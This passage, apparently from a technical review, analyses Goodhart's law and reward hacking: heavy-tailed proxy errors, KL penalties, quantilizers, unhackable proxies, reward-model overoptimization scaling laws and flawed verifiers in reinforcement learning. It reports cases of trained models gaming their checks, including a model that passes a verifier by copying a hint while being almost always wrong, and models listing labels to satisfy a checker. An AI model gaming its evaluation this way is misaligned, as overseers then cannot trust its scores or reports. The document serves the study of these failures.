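Among the survivors, the score M is negatively correlated with G. With β = 5 and a bar at 3, survivors with G = 0 have an average score of 4.0, and those with G = 1 average about 3.7. The worse candidates needed larger errors to clear the bar, and under a power law, larger errors tend to overshoot it by more. As the bar rises, the survivors' average G first increases, then drops sharply, and ends at the level of a random draw.

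If G also follows a power law, the result depends on whether G or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. When large values of G are more common than equally large discrepancies, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 and M becomes an excellent guide. When large discrepancies are more common, the correlation turns negative, though in the example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, this happens only when selecting about one candidate in four million. They have no theorem for a log-normal discrepancy, but in their simulations the average goal rises, falls and rises again, as in the loophole example. They warn that these numerical results may be unreliable.

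From the power-law case they draw a rule of thumb. Let ρ be the correlation between M and G over the whole pool. Selecting a smaller top fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 supports keeping roughly the top half and no fewer. A correlation of 0.99 supports keeping no fewer than the top 14%, and to select the top 1% safely one would need 0.99995.

These alarming numbers depend on strong assumptions, namely that the goal is bounded and that the discrepancy is independent of it and has a power-law tail. The rule also drops a constant that depends on β, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. If both G and ξ are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own limit is exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of ξ divided by that of G. At a correlation of 0.99, this allows keeping as few as two candidates in a hundred billion, and the average G keeps rising even under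 stricter selection. We can't tell which limit applies from a correlation measured over the whole pool, because it barely reflects the tails.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

The discrepancy ξ is often not independent of G, though assuming independence simplifies proofs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case without that assumption. In it, ξ has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, so M appears unbiased and equally precise for good and bad candidates. But the tail of ξ gets heavier as G decreases, so the very highest scores go mostly to very bad candidates. The average G of the selected candidates then falls without limit as the selection threshold rises.

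Feedback between a system and its users might produce this kind of dependence. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a program recommends items, each represented by a number, to a user whose preference drifts towards whatever the program has already shown. After each item the user asks for something higher or lower, and the program moves in that direction by a fixed step, whose size is the only thing to choose. M and G both score the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but M underestimates how much the preference drifts. Across 100,000 random step sizes, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The step size with the highest G had a G of about 56,500, while the one with the highest M had a G of 986. The program contains no machine learning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as a sign that such failures can't be ruled out, not as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

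Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and sort outcomes into four cases, according to what happens as the bar rises without limit.

| Case | What happens in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays informative among top scorers, and G approaches its maximum | G has a heavy tail, and ξ is independent with a light one |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but G still approaches its maximum | G and ξ are normal, and G varies more |
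| Weak | The average G stays below some level short of its maximum | G is bounded, and ξ is independent and exponential |
| Strong | G approaches its minimum | Large discrepancies fall on candidates with low G |

The 2025 paper uses "weak" and "strong" differently from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 paper. A bounded goal with an independent power-law discrepancy counts as strong in the 2024 paper, because the correlation turns negative, but as weak in the 2025 paper, because G returns to its average and not to its minimum. The 2025 labels describe only the limit. The rare loophole counts as "no Goodhart" because every candidate with a score far above 100 has the bonus, and M ranks those candidates perfectly. But picking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of the best of 100 would still have given a worse result.

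In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the goal G is never negative and averages 1, and the discrepancy follows a power law and tends to be large when G is small. As the bar m rises, the average G of the survivors shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. They conclude that a lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster, contrary to what one might expect. This conclusion depends on measuring selection by the height of the bar. A lighter tail also leaves fewer survivors at any given bar, and the two effects cancel if we keep a fixed fraction instead. Keeping the top 1% gives an average G of about 0.01 whatever b is. In this example, G collapses because the discrepancy depends on it, and the weight of the tail makes almost no difference at a fixed fraction.

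### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

Developers who tune language models on human preferences usually score answers with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They know this measure is imperfect. To keep training away from answers where the reward model is unreliable, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually proportional to the *KL divergence* of the new model's distribution P from the starting model's distribution Q, which is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P.

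Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the discrepancy has a heavy tail. Suppose that under the starting model, the chance of an M above t is 1/t³. A new model gives 1% of its answers an M above 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. That adds at least 10 to the average M, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving only 0.001% of answers an M above 1,000,000 instead also adds at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. So a model's average M can be arbitrarily high while its divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily small. If G has a light tail, a model that close to the starting model can't have a much better G on average, so almost all of the gain in M is error.

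With a light tail, the trick requires a larger divergence. If the probability that M exceeds t is e^(−t), each of the two changes requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if G and ξ are independent and light-tailed, and G has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal model reach any average G.

It also matters whether the error is independent of G. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, G is normal with variance 1. The measure is exact when G lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with variance 4. All the tails are light and the error averages zero at every value of G, but extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average G as 0. The correct limit is 1, because a candidate at the top of the range needs the smallest error to reach an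 extreme score. With either limit, the average G stops improving.

These theorems prove that bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that M and the divergence both grow during training, and that G may grow with them. They also examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of randomly generated texts were mostly close to normally distributed, though one test on the larger model was ambiguous. A search for texts that the larger model overrated found none that would raise the average reward much at a small divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't guarantee them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

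If the tails are light, something else must explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports true quality falling after too much optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so answers that earn undeserved reward are also worse. They acknowledge that the reward models in that paper may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

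### Sampling from the top fraction

A different safeguard, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called a *quantilizer*, works for any tail and any dependence. To illustrate the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. As *When to use quantilization* defines it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by the stated objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be what people ordinarily do in that situation.

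The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and C(a) a cost that the measure overlooks, which is never negative. Picking at random from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected cost ≤ Σ C(a) D(a) / q = (average cost in the base distribution) / q.

If each candidate with the bonus in the loophole example also does 1,000 units of unmeasured damage, a random draw does 1 unit on average. With q = 1%, the bound on average damage is 100 units. The actual average is also exactly 100, because a tenth of the top 1% have the bonus. *When to use quantilization* reports that no other method gives a better guarantee when the overlooked costs could fall on any action.

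The average G depends on q but not on how many candidates one draws. It is about 1.7 at q = 10%, 2.4 at 1%, 1.7 again at 0.2%, and 0 at 0.1%, where only candidates with the bonus are left. The bound limits the damage, but a bad choice of q can still eliminate all the benefit of selection.

Quantilizers avoid the problem with the KL penalty because they limit how much more likely any outcome can become. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so making a very rare outcome far more likely adds little to the penalty. For example, raising the share of answers with an M above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% makes them ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1% can't make anything more than 100 times as likely.

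Quantilization makes rare useful actions as hard to reach as rare dangerous ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a model of ordinary human behaviour is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry problems. A smaller q can make rare successes more likely, but it weakens the guarantee in the same proportion. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. Two choices at q = 1% can make a harmful pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The guarantee also offers little protection unless the base distribution is fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* defends that assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to list some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they frequently make themselves.

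### The facts that decide the outcome

Selection guarantees a high M. Whether G is also high depends on how common large gaps between M and G are compared with equally large values of G, whether those gaps occur in good or bad candidates, and whether the fraction kept is small enough for rare errors to dominate it. None of these conditions follows from the fact that something is optimizing. Two searches with the same measure and selection pressure can produce different results because they draw on different pools of candidates.

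Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know these facts in advance for general-purpose AI, because no one can write G as a formula and so no one can determine the tail of the discrepancy. They treat the strong case as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimize. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst case the likely one. Their better argument is that a measure of human preferences leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained, which gives the discrepancy many directions in which to grow.

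People can also judge a candidate without a formula for G. In the loophole example, checking ten random candidates out of 10,000 would reveal the error about 1% of the time. Checking the ten highest scorers would almost certainly reveal it, since nearly all of them would have the bonus. Selection concentrates among the winners the errors that raise scores, so people who examine the winners before relying on them can find these errors more easily, provided they can tell a bad winner from a good one.

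## Objectives that leave out something of value

A measure can be free of errors and still miss part of the goal. Suppose a school values basic skills, q₁, and creative thinking, q₂, equally, so that G = q₁ + q₂, but it tests only basic skills, so that M = q₁. The discrepancy M − G is then −q₂. This can matter even if pupils earn every point honestly. Selecting on M does harm only if a higher q₁ tends to come with a lower q₂, which depends on whether the two compete for a scarce resource.

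### Competition for effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses economic theory to examine a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the narrow skills on the test. Both effects can occur, because rewarding one task increases effort but also shifts effort away from other tasks.

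Their model gives the best reward when nobody can measure thinking skills. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of the same amount of effort on thinking skills. Let k be the effort on thinking skills that a teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If the test measures effort on basic skills exactly, and teachers would teach some of both without a bonus, the best reward per unit is

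α = B₁ − k·B₂.

If nearly every extra hour spent teaching basic skills is taken from teaching thinking skills, and the two are worth the same, the best reward is close to zero. If teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, k is negative and the school should pay more than B₁. Whether an incomplete test is a good basis for pay therefore depends on k.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The owner can easily measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, and the builder can move attention freely between speed and those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to speed. The fixed wage works because the builder is willing to do some work without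 a bonus and doesn't mind how the owner wants that time divided.

This remedy suits only some kinds of AI. If GenProg gave every program the same fitness, its programs would drift at random. A language model that already follows instructions is more like the builder, since it does useful work without further selection. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and reserving strong rewards for the first.

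### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter standard would be a proxy that is safe however a search uses it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when such a proxy exists. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Skalse and colleagues call M and G *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

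M(π) < M(π′) but G(π) > G(π′),

where M and G stand for the average total reward under each measure. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising M can never lower G. The definition makes no reference to how the agent learns.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 never reverses a ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning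 the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, cleaning the attic half the time and no other room gives M = 0.5 and G = 0.5. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time gives M = 0.4 and G = 1.4, so the first policy has the higher M but the lower G.

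Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so M and G each increase in a fixed direction through the space of policies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises M and lowers G. If the available policies fill a region of the space, two of them differ by such a step. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all the policies exactly as G does, or rate them all equally. The same is true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because these sets also fill a region.

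This result need not hold for a finite set of policies, because its members are separate points. If we gradually turn the direction of M away from G, two policies can become tied on M before any pair changes order. Skalse and colleagues claim that a proxy of this kind exists for any finite set with at least two distinct policies, which is slightly too broad. If there are exactly two policies and G ranks them differently, a proxy can only agree with G, tie them or reverse them. Where such proxies do exist, they may simplify G very little. In one environment with four deterministic policies, a proxy could tie only one pair without tying all four.

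*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should include a threshold below which the true reward must fall. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since a search may never meet the two policies that M ranks wrongly. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A cleaning robot that starts out idle and learns from the attic-and-bedroom proxy would end up cleaning two rooms, a clear improvement. It would do harm if it had been cleaning the kitchen and had to give that up to clean the attic more often.

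### Limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result by assuming that everything of value competes for resources. Its model describes the world by L attributes that people care about. G increases with each attribute, but the proxy includes only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum.

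If optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a higher score. This can be acceptable if the omitted attributes matter little or their minimums are tolerable.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which thorough optimization of the proxy eventually pushes G below any chosen level. First, for every level of G, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The first condition usually holds because further improvements bring diminishing returns or become harder to make. It fails if, for example, giving up a unit of one attribute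 always yields an equally valuable unit of another, because G then stays the same.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. It is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, which gives a total value of about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. Optimizing the proxy therefore leaves people worse off if the system started at a total of 17, but better off if it started at 10.

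This example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, though they say it does. Squaring makes negative values use up resources too, so pushing well-being below zero would free nothing for revenue, and the loss stops at 14.1. Losses can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources for the others.

One remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy scores the remaining attributes as G would, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in G. This is difficult because the robot has to protect attributes that nobody listed.

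Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the gain in G from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. People put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, let the robot make a small change, and choose again. In the recommender example, these are the attributes that are currently lowest. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources, moves slowly enough for people to react, and the included attributes are more sensitive than the omitted ones. If the robot may waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch off at once.

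In theory, combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. People include the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective, and the robot holds the others constant. But people must still be able to tell which attributes have become scarce, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure.

### A proof that some loss is certain

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI agents and conclude that reward hacking is not a correctable bug. Their main proof uses four axioms: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort is limited. They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, with diminishing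 returns to effort on each.

Let wᵢ be the true weight of quality i and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation. Wang and Huang call λ, a number between 0 and 1, the *alignment gap*. It describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's goal. The agent's weights are

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured quality.

The proof compares the agent's division of effort with the best one. For simplicity, we assume that every quality receives some effort under both. At the best division, the last bit of effort adds the same amount to G whichever quality receives it. The agent's division satisfies the same condition, but with the agent's weights in place of the true ones. The ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one.

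Suppose an unmeasured quality received at least as much effort as under the best division. Since no quality has a lower ratio, the condition would require at least as much effort on every other quality and strictly more on the measured ones, which would exceed the budget. Each unmeasured quality must therefore receive less effort than under the best division, and because that division is unique, G must be lower.

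For an example, take two qualities with true weights of 1 and one unit of effort, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only the first quality and also gives it a weight of 1. At λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. With square roots, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so it splits 80/20, and

G = √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34.

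An even split would give about 1.41, so the loss is about 5%. At λ = 0.9 the agent puts 99% of its effort into the measured quality, and the loss is about 23%. In this example the loss can't exceed 29%, however wide the gap. The theorem establishes that there is some loss, but its size depends on the weights and on how quickly returns diminish.

Wang and Huang propose the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight as a *distortion index* that developers could compute before deployment. They are wrong to say that a measured quality with an index below 1 receives too little effort. If the evaluation in the example gives the measured quality a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, the quality's index at λ = 0.5 is 0.9, but it still receives 76% of the effort. Developers would need to compare the indices with one another. Wang and Huang do make this comparison when they explain sycophancy as over-investment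 in user satisfaction, since their explanation requires the evaluation to overvalue satisfaction relative to accuracy.

The axiom about evaluation is also more restrictive than it looks. Wang and Huang's proof works because their model gives some qualities no weight at all in the evaluation. They say they place no restriction on how the evaluation condenses quality, and they count a single overall score as one dimension. But a single score could equal G exactly, and maximizing it would then cause no distortion.

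A similar problem affects the Proxy Compression Hypothesis in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The survey argues that reward hacking arises partly because evaluators compress complex human goals into simple scores, so a valid proof and a fabricated one might receive the same score. This is harmful because the proofs differ in value. Giving equal scores to two equally good answers also discards information, but it doesn't mislead the search.

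### What happens as coverage shrinks

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows without bound as developers give agents more tools. Their fifth axiom is that combinations of tools create new dimensions of quality. If each tool and each pair of tools creates one dimension, ten tools create 55 and a hundred create 5,050. It follows that if evaluation work grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the measured share of these dimensions falls towards zero. They then cite their first theorem to conclude that distortion rises as this share falls, but that theorem only compares the agent's division of effort with the best division at a given level of coverage, not across different levels.

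The conclusion can be false in the square-root example. With 100 equally important qualities, one of them measured, and λ = 0.5, the measured quality gets about 3.9% of the effort instead of 1%, and each of the others gets about 0.97%. The loss is about 0.5%, a tenth of the loss with two qualities. The agent underweights all 99 unmeasured qualities by the same factor, so it still divides effort correctly among them.

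The table shows the share of G lost when the evaluation measures only one quality. In the upper two rows, that quality has a reward weight of 1. In the lower two, its reward weight equals the total number of qualities, as if the evaluation had one unit of weight for each quality and put all of them on the one it measures.

| Reward weight and gap | 1 of 2 measured | 1 of 10 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 |
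|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, λ = 0.5 | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Weight 1, λ = 0.9 | 23% | 42% | 23% | 4% |
| Weight grows with the number of qualities, λ = 0.5 | 11% | 45% | 80% | 94% |
| Weight grows with the number of qualities, λ = 0.9 | 26% | 65% | 89% | 96% |

With a constant reward weight, the loss can rise at first as more qualities go unmeasured, but it eventually falls towards zero. It keeps rising only if the weight on the measured quality also increases. That assumption may be realistic, for instance if developers train an agent intensively on a single score however many things they care about, but none of the five axioms includes it.

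The other definitions in Wang and Huang's paper don't support the claim either. The distortion index of an unmeasured quality doesn't rise, because it is 1 − λ at every level of coverage. *Contract incompleteness* does rise, but it is only the unmeasured share of the dimensions. They define *alignment loss* as the best possible G minus the G the agent achieves, and in the example this falls from about 0.07 with two qualities to 0.05 with 100.

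Wang and Huang also state, without a full proof, a corollary that a wider alignment gap increases alignment loss more when coverage is lower. With 100 qualities and a constant reward weight, widening λ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 22 percentage points to the loss if the evaluation measures one quality, but about 39 if it measures nine, so the corollary fails here too. Adding tools might still make reward hacking worse for other reasons, such as giving an agent more ways to interfere with its evaluation, but Wang and Huang only conjecture this.

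### Network weights and outcomes

One objection is that intuitions from classical optimization mislead people about deep learning by suggesting that any variable an objective omits will probably go to an extreme value. The weights of a neural network mostly stay moderate during training, and in one mathematical limit of very wide networks, the average change in a weight approaches zero.

The theorems, however, concern outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes are things people care about in the world, such as content diversity, not the parameters of the system that affects them. A recommender could show everyone the same profitable video even if none of its weights were unusually large. Many tiny changes to weights can also greatly change what a network does.

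This answers the objection as stated, but the example of the weights still shows how much the theorem depends on competition for resources. An omitted attribute is at risk when improving the score uses something that the attribute also depends on. Pushing one weight to an extreme usually frees nothing that would raise the score, so training does not favor it. The same is true of sacrificing some outcomes people care about. A recommender that shows more profitable videos has less room for varied ones, but a chatbot that learns to write more clearly may also become easier to check.

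The theorem also assumes that optimization continues until the proxy is as high as it can go. Training starts from a particular network and stops after a limited time, so it may end while G is still rising. How far training gets depends on the learning method, even though the theorem applies to any optimizer.

Critics also object that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, doesn't behave as if it wanted text that is easy to predict, even though training put enormous pressure on it to predict text accurately. The theorem doesn't imply that it should, because a system produced by a search process need not pursue what the search favours.

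## Experiments that keep the measure and change the optimizer

If gaming comes from the measure, a gap between the measure and the true goal should appear with any optimizer. To test this, researchers would optimize the same measure in several ways and score the results on both the measure and the true goal. The true goal is usually impractical to observe, so the closest experiments use a stand-in for it.

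### One reward model and two optimizers

The best-known of these experiments is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score was the proxy M, and the gold model's score was G.

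"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) optimized a language model's answers against each of several proxy reward models, which were trained to imitate a "gold" reward model. It did this by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, and by reinforcement learning, which changes it. Under both methods, the answers' gold reward model score first rose and then fell.

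To measure how far each method had moved the answers from those of the starting model, they used KL divergence. For best-of-n this depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The best of 1,000 is about 5.9 nats from the starting model, and the best of 60,000 is about 10. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's average G to zero. The fitted formulas are

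- best-of-n: G = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Under best-of-n, G peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The divergence grows slowly with n, so best-of-n loses its gains slowly as n increases. If G peaked at n = 150, the formula implies that it would return to zero at about n = 26 million.

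Nobody has tested the formula that far. But Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They think the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n before G peaked and then declined. That doesn't make it safer, because a model can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal M, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between M and G at first but reached a higher peak in G.

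Under both methods, larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons led to a higher G. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised M at a given divergence but did not measurably improve G, so its effect was similar to early stopping. This result may depend on the training settings.

This is good evidence that the rise and fall doesn't depend on one training algorithm. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the language model, the proxies and the gold model all used the GPT-3 design. The gold model is also not a person, and its mistakes may resemble those of the proxies trained on its labels.

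### Preference tuning without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same preference data but different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

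Win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point. When that movement was loosely constrained, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from the fit which of the two older methods these newer ones resemble.

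Rafailov and colleagues explain that a gap can arise even without a reward model, because the training data are still incomplete. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one judgement that A is better than B and one that B is better than A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a model that almost always answers C can still reach the lowest loss, although nobody ever judged C.

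### Small problems without neural networks

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied problems small enough to solve without a neural network, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They used value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates how much reward each state leads to until the estimates stop changing. For each environment, they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They used two rules to vary the optimization pressure, which is how strictly the agent follows the proxy.

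In 19.3% of the experiments, G reached a peak and then fell as optimization pressure increased. This figure depends on how the environments and proxies were sampled, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in reinforcement learning in general.

Their explanation relies on M and G each increasing in a fixed direction through the space of policies. Suppose an agent faces two separate choices and takes a certain action with probability x in one and y in the other. Let M = 2x + y and G = 2x − y, and start at x = y = 0.5, where G is 0.5. The fastest way to increase M is to raise x twice as fast as y. This also increases G, which reaches 1.25 when x = 1 and y = 0.75. Since x can go no higher, M can then increase only if y rises, and G falls to 1 as y reaches 1.

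The agent in this example runs out of changes that improve both M and G, even though no resource is scarce. This would happen whatever method it used to find them.

The same geometry gives a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of M and G. Designers stop optimizing when the gain in M per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its steepest possible value. In the example that threshold is about 1.8, and the gain per unit drops from 2.2 to 1 when x reaches its limit, so the rule stops the agent at the peak. The rule prevented every decline in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Reward is lost because the rule must prevent a decline in any true goal within the angle, and most of those goals would have kept improving.

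### Errors in automatic checkers

Developers now often train language models on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker, or *verifier*, accepts or rejects each answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a verifier with a known flaw. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

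Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on example answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40% would fail it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Best-of-n sampling against this verifier should give a very different result. The verifier gives every accepted answer the same score, so selection can't favour the wrong ones over the correct ones. If the starting model answered each prompt in the proportions of its training examples, the best of 16 would almost always pass and would be correct about half the time. Reinforcement learning can do much worse because it changes the model that produces the next batch of answers.

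Moya and colleagues work out when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and h the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − h). If p rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 30% to 45%, correct answers fall from 35% to 33% even though the reward rises. Accepted wrong answers also influence each training step in proportion to h, so an increase in h can lead to further increases.

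The starting share can therefore determine the outcome. In a simpler problem with a non-neural policy, Moya and colleagues used the same verifier and training method but varied the starting value of h. Correctness rose throughout training when h started at 10%, rose and then fell when h started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when h started at 50%.

Moya and colleagues deliberately put the errors into the model, so their experiment shows how training amplifies a flaw that a model already exploits, not how often models discover one during training. They describe a study by Helff and colleagues (2026) in which models did pick up a shortcut during training. The models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but they listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted this.

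Moya and colleagues also prove that records of training on a flawed verifier can't reveal the verifier's errors, since the records would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding the errors requires some outside check of correctness. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

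A falling curve doesn't always mean that M and G have separated. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs with proofs in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker. Reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.581, and later training showed signs of over-optimization. The checker gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed verification, and it scored both the training and held-out problems. Comparing the two rewards can therefore show that the model does poorly on new problems, but not that it has drifted from what the designers wanted.

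### Selecting answers after training

Best-of-n is also used to choose outputs from a finished model, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that it can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed. An experiment in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) suggests that selection can also lose its value for a reason other than reward hacking.

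One experiment tested a language model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and counted an answer as a success only if it met every requirement, including one on format. Training with DPO raised the success rate of single answers from 30.2% to 64.7%. But when a scoring system picked one answer out of 16, training lowered the success rate from 73.4% to 67.3%. The gain from selection therefore shrank from 43 percentage points to less than three.

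Before training, the part of the scorer that checked format ranked a random success above a random failure 92% of the time. After training, it did so only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. This drop doesn't show that the model learned to fool the scorer, because even a perfect format checker would have dropped almost as much. A perfect checker gives a success the same score as a failure that has the right format. If s is the share of failures with the right format, and ties count as half, it ranks the success higher with probability 1 − s/2. Training raised s from 16% to 96%, which would lower a perfect checker's figure from 92% to 52%.

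The format checker still recognized badly formatted answers, but optimization had removed nearly all of them, leaving few failures that this part of the measure could detect. A drop in a measure's accuracy after optimization therefore doesn't by itself show that anything has exploited the measure.

### One faulty evaluator and three evolutionary searches

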